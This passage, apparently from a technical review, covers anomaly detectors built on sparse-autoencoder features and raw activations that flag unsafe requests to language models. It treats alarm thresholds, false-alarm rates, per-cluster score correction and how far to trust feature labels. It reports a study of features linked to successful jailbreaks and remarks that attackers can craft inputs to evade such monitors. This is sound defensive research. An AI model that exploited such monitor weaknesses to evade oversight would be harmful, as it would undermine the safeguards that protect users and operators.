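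The Markov score fails most clearly on CLINC150. On the smaller model, catching 95% of the anomalies would mean flagging 83% of normal requests. The reason may be that the reference set is so varied, since normal transitions score higher when many different features can follow the same one. If the same ten features always follow feature $i$, each has a probability of about 0.1 and adds 2.3 to the score. If 1,000 different features follow it equally often, each adds about 6.9, which is much closer to the score of an unseen transition.

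The failure is less severe on the larger model, where the Markov detector would flag 48% of normal requests, compared with 64% for the likelihood ratio, even though the Markov detector's AUROC is slightly lower. For the smaller model, the paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.013, compared with 0.645 for the baseline. That is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.739 on the same data, so it may be an error.

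### Options when layers are missing

The simplest option is to use whichever covered layer works best on held-out data. This requires some known anomalies, preferably of several types, and new detector settings for each layer. Without any known anomalies, a middle-to-late layer is a reasonable default, but the results for jailbreaks and Gemma 4 show that it can be a poor one.

Raw activations can cover the layers without SAEs and require little extra computation. A detector could compute a Mahalanobis distance at every layer and add SAE scores where they are available, after converting each score to a z-score using held-out normal inputs. A plain average would give two SAE scores very little weight against 32 activation scores, so the builder might first average each group separately. None of these studies tested such a mixture. The transition score has no obvious substitute. It could be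 computed from features at layers 23 and 29, but Shaheen and Mendelson tested only consecutive layers, and six layers of processing would probably make the transitions less regular.

Training the missing SAEs may take less compute than Gemma Scope suggests. Chen and colleagues trained each of theirs in under five minutes on a single older graphics card, using about 206,000 stored activations. Storing that many for all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 54 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and training all the SAEs would take less than three hours. Training is this fast because the SAEs cover only the last token of each response, whereas the SAE for layer 8 in the Gemma 4 atlas was trained on about 410 million activations. An SAE trained only on last tokens is adequate for a detector that uses only that token, but it may lack features for subjects absent from its training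 data. *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes reducing the compute needed for broader SAEs by training them for groups of layers.

Another possibility is a dictionary that spans several layers. A crosscoder reads the activations of several layers together and rebuilds all of them from one set of features:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,z + b_\ell$$

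If an unfamiliar concept persists through 20 layers, separate SAEs may count it as new 20 times, whereas a crosscoder can represent it with a single feature. The *gemma scope 2 4b it* model card lists crosscoders for every base Gemma 3 model but not for the instruction-tuned versions, and they cover only some of the layers.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, and a cross-layer version lets one feature contribute to the outputs of several later layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allocates active transcoder features dynamically across layers, so the number at each layer can vary with the input. A detector might be able to use that variation, which an ordinary top-k SAE doesn't provide.

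However, transcoders may lose more information than SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing Gemma 2 2B's MLP outputs with a transcoder's predictions harmed performance more than replacing them with an SAE's reconstructions at the same sparsity. None of the detection studies described here used crosscoders or transcoders, so a builder who tries them should also run a detector on raw activations from the same layers for comparison.

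## Setting the alarm threshold and examining what it flags

A detector raises an alarm when an input's anomaly score passes a chosen threshold. The threshold determines how many harmless inputs a reviewer must read for each harmful one. This ratio is hard to infer from the detector's AUROC.

### Choosing the threshold on held-out normal inputs

The builder scores normal inputs that were not used to fit the detector, then sets the threshold so that the intended share of them score above it. With 1,000 of these inputs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 950th score in ascending order.

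The threshold shouldn't be set on the fitting data, because a detector usually gives lower scores to the inputs it was fitted on. Suppose activations follow a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, and a builder fits a Mahalanobis distance without shrinkage on 10,000 of them. The average squared distance is 4,096 on those inputs but about 6,900 on new inputs from the same distribution. A threshold that flags 5% of the fitting data would flag nearly every new input.

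Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far a held-out threshold can go wrong. If the target rate is $q$ and the builder has $m$ held-out inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{true false alarm rate} \le q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and a 5% target, 1,000 inputs guarantee a rate below 9.3%, and guaranteeing a rate below 6% takes about 18,400. The bound is conservative because it holds for every possible threshold at once. When a threshold is set from 1,000 inputs, the actual rate typically differs from the 5% target by about 0.7 percentage points. Stricter targets need more data because at a target of 0.1%, only one of the 1,000 scores lies above the threshold.

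All of this assumes that later normal inputs resemble the held-out ones. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a threshold can meet its target false-alarm rate even if the detector misses every unsafe input.

Suresh and colleagues set their threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean score of the training data. This works well if scores follow a normal distribution, as their energy scores nearly did. On clean stories, 97.7% of scores were below the mean plus two standard deviations, which is what a normal distribution predicts. If the scores are skewed, a percentile of held-out scores is a safer threshold.

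### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unsafe. On LLaMA3 8B, the masked cluster distance (FreqMask-KM) catches 45.7% of unsafe inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. It would therefore catch about 46 of the unsafe inputs and miss about 54, while also flagging 495 of the 9,900 safe inputs. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real, even though its AUROC is 0.937.

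That percentage is the precision. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is unsafe, and the detector catches a share $t$ of them at a false alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were unsafe, precision would fall below 1%. The supervised linear probe catches 90.5% of unsafe inputs on the same model, but its precision in the original example would still be only 15% because it also produces 495 false alarms. A detector that caught 46 unsafe inputs would need a false alarm rate below 0.5% for half its alarms to be real.

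AUROC doesn't show this because it gives equal weight to all false alarm rates. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate, from 0 to 100%. Rates below 5% make up a twentieth of that range, so a detector could catch nothing there and still have an AUROC of 0.95. In Shaheen and Mendelson's tests on AGNews, one of the four detectors for the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.92, but catching 95% of the off-topic articles would have meant flagging 41% of the permitted ones.

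The best threshold therefore depends on how common anomalies are. Suresh and colleagues tested several thresholds on clean stories and on stories with typos in 80% of the words. The last column of the table applies their rates to 10,000 stories, 100 of which contain typos.

| Threshold above the mean | Clean stories flagged | Misspelt stories flagged | Precision if 1% are misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|
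| 1 standard deviation | 14.8% | 100% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 100% | 13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.8% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 98.2% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 88.6% | 82% |

With equal numbers of clean and misspelt stories, a threshold of two standard deviations gives the highest accuracy. When misspelt stories are rare, that threshold produces more than two false alarms for each true one, so an operator with limited time for review might prefer three standard deviations. Few real anomalies are as easy to detect as these, so raising the threshold usually adds far more missed cases than it does here.

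### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

The most serious problem in use is that harmless inputs also score highly if the reference set contains nothing like them. Chen and colleagues measured this by adding two harmless collections to the normal test inputs: HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a sensible continuation of an everyday description, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which contains ordinary requests to an assistant. The AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models, and was worse than guessing on three.

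This is a severe test, because the two collections supply more than half of the normal inputs. But even a smaller share of unfamiliar inputs can cause many false alarms. On Qwen2 1.5B, the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms flagged 92% of the new inputs. If 1,000 of the 9,900 harmless inputs in the earlier example came from such sources, the detector would raise 1,365 false alarms and only 29 true ones.

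An operator facing that many false alarms may raise the threshold, which lets more unsafe inputs through. Chen and colleagues warn that this could leave a system less safe than a well-tuned supervised classifier would, and they don't recommend using an anomaly detector as the only safeguard.

An overall false alarm rate can also hide much higher rates for particular kinds of request. Of the 98 LLaMA3 clusters with at least ten safe test inputs, 71 had every safe input score below the common threshold, but in seven, more than half scored above it. A 5% false alarm rate can therefore mean no false alarms for most users and frequent ones for a few. Shaheen and Mendelson warn that their own detector may reject requests unevenly across topics and user groups. They recommend setting the threshold on representative traffic and monitoring errors over time.

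### Correcting the scores cluster by cluster

Chen and colleagues found that the clusters could help reduce these false alarms. In each model, half of the unsafe inputs fell into two to nine of the 50 to 200 clusters, and half of the new harmless inputs fell into one to three. These two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model, so a detector could lower scores where the harmless inputs were concentrated without lowering them where the unsafe inputs were.

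The correction replaces the score $s(x)$ of an input in cluster $c$ with

$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c$$

and applies one threshold to $g$. Suppose two inputs both score 10, one in a cluster with many unsafe examples and the other in a cluster with many new harmless ones. If $a_c$ is 1 in both clusters and $b_c$ is −6 in the first and −14 in the second, the corrected scores are 4 and −4, and the tie is gone. Using the same $a$ and $b$ everywhere would achieve nothing, because it would leave the order of the inputs unchanged.

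The researchers estimate the two numbers by logistic regression, using labelled examples. Most clusters contain few of these, so the method first fits one pair $(a_0, b_0)$ to all the examples together, then fits each cluster with a penalty for moving away from that pair:

$$\min_{a,b}\; \sum_{i \in c} w_i\, \ell(y_i,\, a s_i + b) + \lambda\big[(a-a_0)^2 + (b-b_0)^2\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for unsafe examples and 0 for safe ones, and $\ell$ is the logistic loss. The weights $w_i$ correct for labelling a larger share of some groups than of others. A cluster with no labelled examples keeps $(a_0, b_0)$, while one with many can move far from those values. The value of $a_c$ may be negative, which helps in clusters where unsafe inputs are closer to the centre than safe ones.

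The table shows FreqMask-KM before and after a correction that used 1% of the unsafe inputs, 1% of the new harmless inputs and half of the familiar safe ones.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | New harmless inputs flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
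| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

With the same correction, LearnedMask-LoRA scored between 0.976 and 0.990 and beat the supervised linear probe on every model. About ten labelled unsafe examples were enough to raise FreqMask-KM to between 0.730 and 0.892.

The share of unsafe inputs caught is harder to interpret. After the correction, FreqMask-KM caught 91% on LLaMA3 at a 5% false alarm rate. The same comparison gives 13.7% for the uncorrected detector, far below the 45.7% in the main results. Yet the paper describes both thresholds as allowing 5% false alarms on familiar safe inputs. The lower figure would make sense if the researchers had set its threshold on all the normal inputs, including the new ones. Even at 91%, only about 16% of the alarms in the 10,000-input example would come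 from unsafe inputs.

The correction requires unsafe examples, so the method can no longer be described as needing none. It uses one percent of the unsafe inputs, about 3,100 labelled cases, and the operator also needs examples of the new harmless domain. The corrected detector is partly a small supervised classifier that has learned which clusters tend to contain unsafe inputs. On the five models with published figures, a rule based on the cluster alone, without the score, would classify roughly four in five inputs correctly, given equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones.

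This makes the results less informative about new threats. The remaining 99% of the unsafe and new harmless inputs come from the same sources as the labelled 1%, so the test doesn't include an unknown attack or a third unfamiliar domain. An unknown attack that falls in a cluster marked harmless based on the labels could now score lower than before. Attackers can also design inputs to evade detectors that read activations.

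An operator who has no unsafe examples can still add new harmless inputs to the reference set. Feng and colleagues did this successfully with 20 Swahili conversations.

### Tracing an alarm to its features

When a detector raises an alarm, a reviewer needs to know why. Many scores based on SAE features are sums with one term per feature, so the reviewer can sort the features by their terms and read the labels of the largest contributors. In the toy dictionary, for example, features 5 and 6 accounted for nearly all of the squared diagonal distance of {1,5,6}. With the L0 distance, the explanation is the list of new features.

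The alarm may come from a feature that is only weakly active in the input but almost never active on normal inputs. The most strongly active features may not have raised the score. They usually reflect the input's subject, which the reviewer can see by reading it.

Other scores are harder to explain. A Mahalanobis distance on raw activations also splits into terms, but each belongs to a principal component with no label. A reconstruction error shows that the SAE failed to represent part of the activation, but not what that part means. Since SAE features have no clear advantage in detection, an operator could use raw activations to raise the alarm and run the SAE only on flagged inputs to help explain them. This would reduce computation, but the SAE's features might not correspond to whatever triggered the alarm.

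### Technology stories that were business news

Shaheen and Mendelson used decoded features to investigate the technology articles that their business-news detector had missed. They used Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for SAE features, to look up the features in each article's transitions.

One of these articles reported that the computer maker Gateway had narrowed its quarterly loss while integrating an acquisition. Its listed transition between layers 16 and 17 went from a feature labelled "terms related to business acquisitions and financial transactions" to one for significant events and metrics in finance. An article about Intel's profits activated features for economic trends and financial performance. These labels describe business news, which fits the overlap between the AGNews categories. A reviewer who knew of the overlap might change the definition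 of the permitted topic rather than the threshold.

The features are weaker evidence than they first appear. According to the paper, the listed transitions are the active ones with the highest negative log probability, so they are the least typical in each article and raise its anomaly score the most. To explain a low score, the researchers would need to show the unusually probable transitions. They may have described their selection backwards, but as written, the features show only that even each article's less typical transitions had financial labels. The headlines alone are enough to support the claim of overlap.

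The problems are clearer in the reverse test, where technology was the permitted topic. One low-scoring business article was about Microsoft's new instant messaging server. Its listed transitions began at sensible features for software updates and new technology products, but both ended at a feature labelled "terms related to electron interactions and superconductivity", which has nothing to do with the article. The feature may respond to technical language more broadly than its label suggests, and a reviewer who trusted the label would be misled.

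### Features linked to successful jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues tested 9,938 adversarial prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and read features at the last token of each prompt. Another language model graded each response on a five-point scale, and by this measure 4,571 prompts succeeded. From this test, the researchers identified 100 features linked to jailbreaks. Successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 of these features, and unsuccessful ones 5.3.

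Choosing the features required the grades, so the result shows how features can help analyse known jailbreaks, not how to detect new ones. The grader's mistakes also affect the list of features, since a feature that responds to failed jailbreaks the grader tends to mark as successful would look like a feature of successful jailbreaks.

Two other results depend less on that selection. Successful prompts activated more features over the whole dictionary, and counting them requires no labels. A one-class support vector machine that used only the number of extra active features identified 67.4% of successful prompts and wrongly flagged 32% of unsuccessful ones. This is better than chance, but the false alarm rate is far too high for most uses.

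The researchers also fine-tuned the model to move its features on successful prompts towards their average on refused ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on MMLU. The features therefore contain information useful for blocking jailbreaks. But the training seems to have used the average over the whole dictionary, so the result doesn't show that the 100 selected features cause jailbreaks to succeed.

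### How far to trust a feature and its label

Retraining an SAE on the same data can change the explanation of an alarm. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across initializations. Top-k SAEs varied more than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

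These figures depend on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) builds on Paulo and Belrose's approach by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one. It counts a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder give the same pairing and the cosine similarity is above 0.7 for both. More features would count as shared under a looser rule.

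The unstable features may matter most in an alarm. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations. The unstable ones respond mostly to rare details of wording or spelling. The L0 distance and the energy score give rare features a large influence, so their explanations of an alarm are likely to include many features that another SAE would not have.

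However, Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features reflect a small group of directions that recurs between training runs. Each SAE divides this group into features differently. This fits with Suresh and colleagues' finding that retraining their SAE barely changed the distribution of energy scores, so the alarm can be repeatable even when the list of features behind it changes.

Feature labels add a separate source of error. A language model usually writes them by reading examples that activate a feature and guessing what the examples have in common. *DECODE* (2026) warns that these explanations often don't match the feature's behaviour. It also describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but stays off in some arbitrary cases because another feature activates instead. An input can therefore involve weapons even when the "weapons" feature is inactive.

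A reviewer can treat a label as a hypothesis, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends, and test it on new examples, including some that look similar but lack the concept. For the superconductivity feature, the reviewer could compare its activations on articles about superconductors with those on articles about other technical subjects. Finding the same feature in a retrained SAE would not confirm its label, because a stable feature can still have the wrong label.

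Labels may be least reliable on the inputs that a detector flags. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) tested this on image classifiers. GPT-5.5 labeled each feature from the 25 normal images that activated it most, then judged whether the labels of the strongest features fitted each test image. The labels fitted unusual images less often than normal ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. The researchers caution that a mismatch in a late layer may start in an earlier one. Language models may behave differently, but the same problem could arise in them because a label based on normal text may not describe what the feature does on unusual text.

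### Checks for a reported detector

Before relying on published results, a reader can check the following:

1. Find the share of anomalies caught at a false alarm rate that reviewers could handle, then compute the precision for a realistic share of unsafe inputs. If the paper reports only AUROC, this calculation is impossible.
2. Check how the researchers set the threshold, and whether they used enough held-out normal inputs for the rate they claim.
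3. Look for a test on harmless inputs from sources outside the reference set, with the threshold left unchanged.
4. Look for false alarm rates by topic, language or user group as well as overall.
5. Note every use of unsafe examples, including to choose the layer, the mask size or the number of clusters. A detector that used them should face a classifier trained on the same examples.
6. Check that at least one kind of anomaly in the final test played no part in any of those choices.
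7. If the paper explains alarms by features, see whether it selected the features without using the test labels, whether it shows them for ordinary inputs too, and whether a retrained SAE gives a similar explanation.
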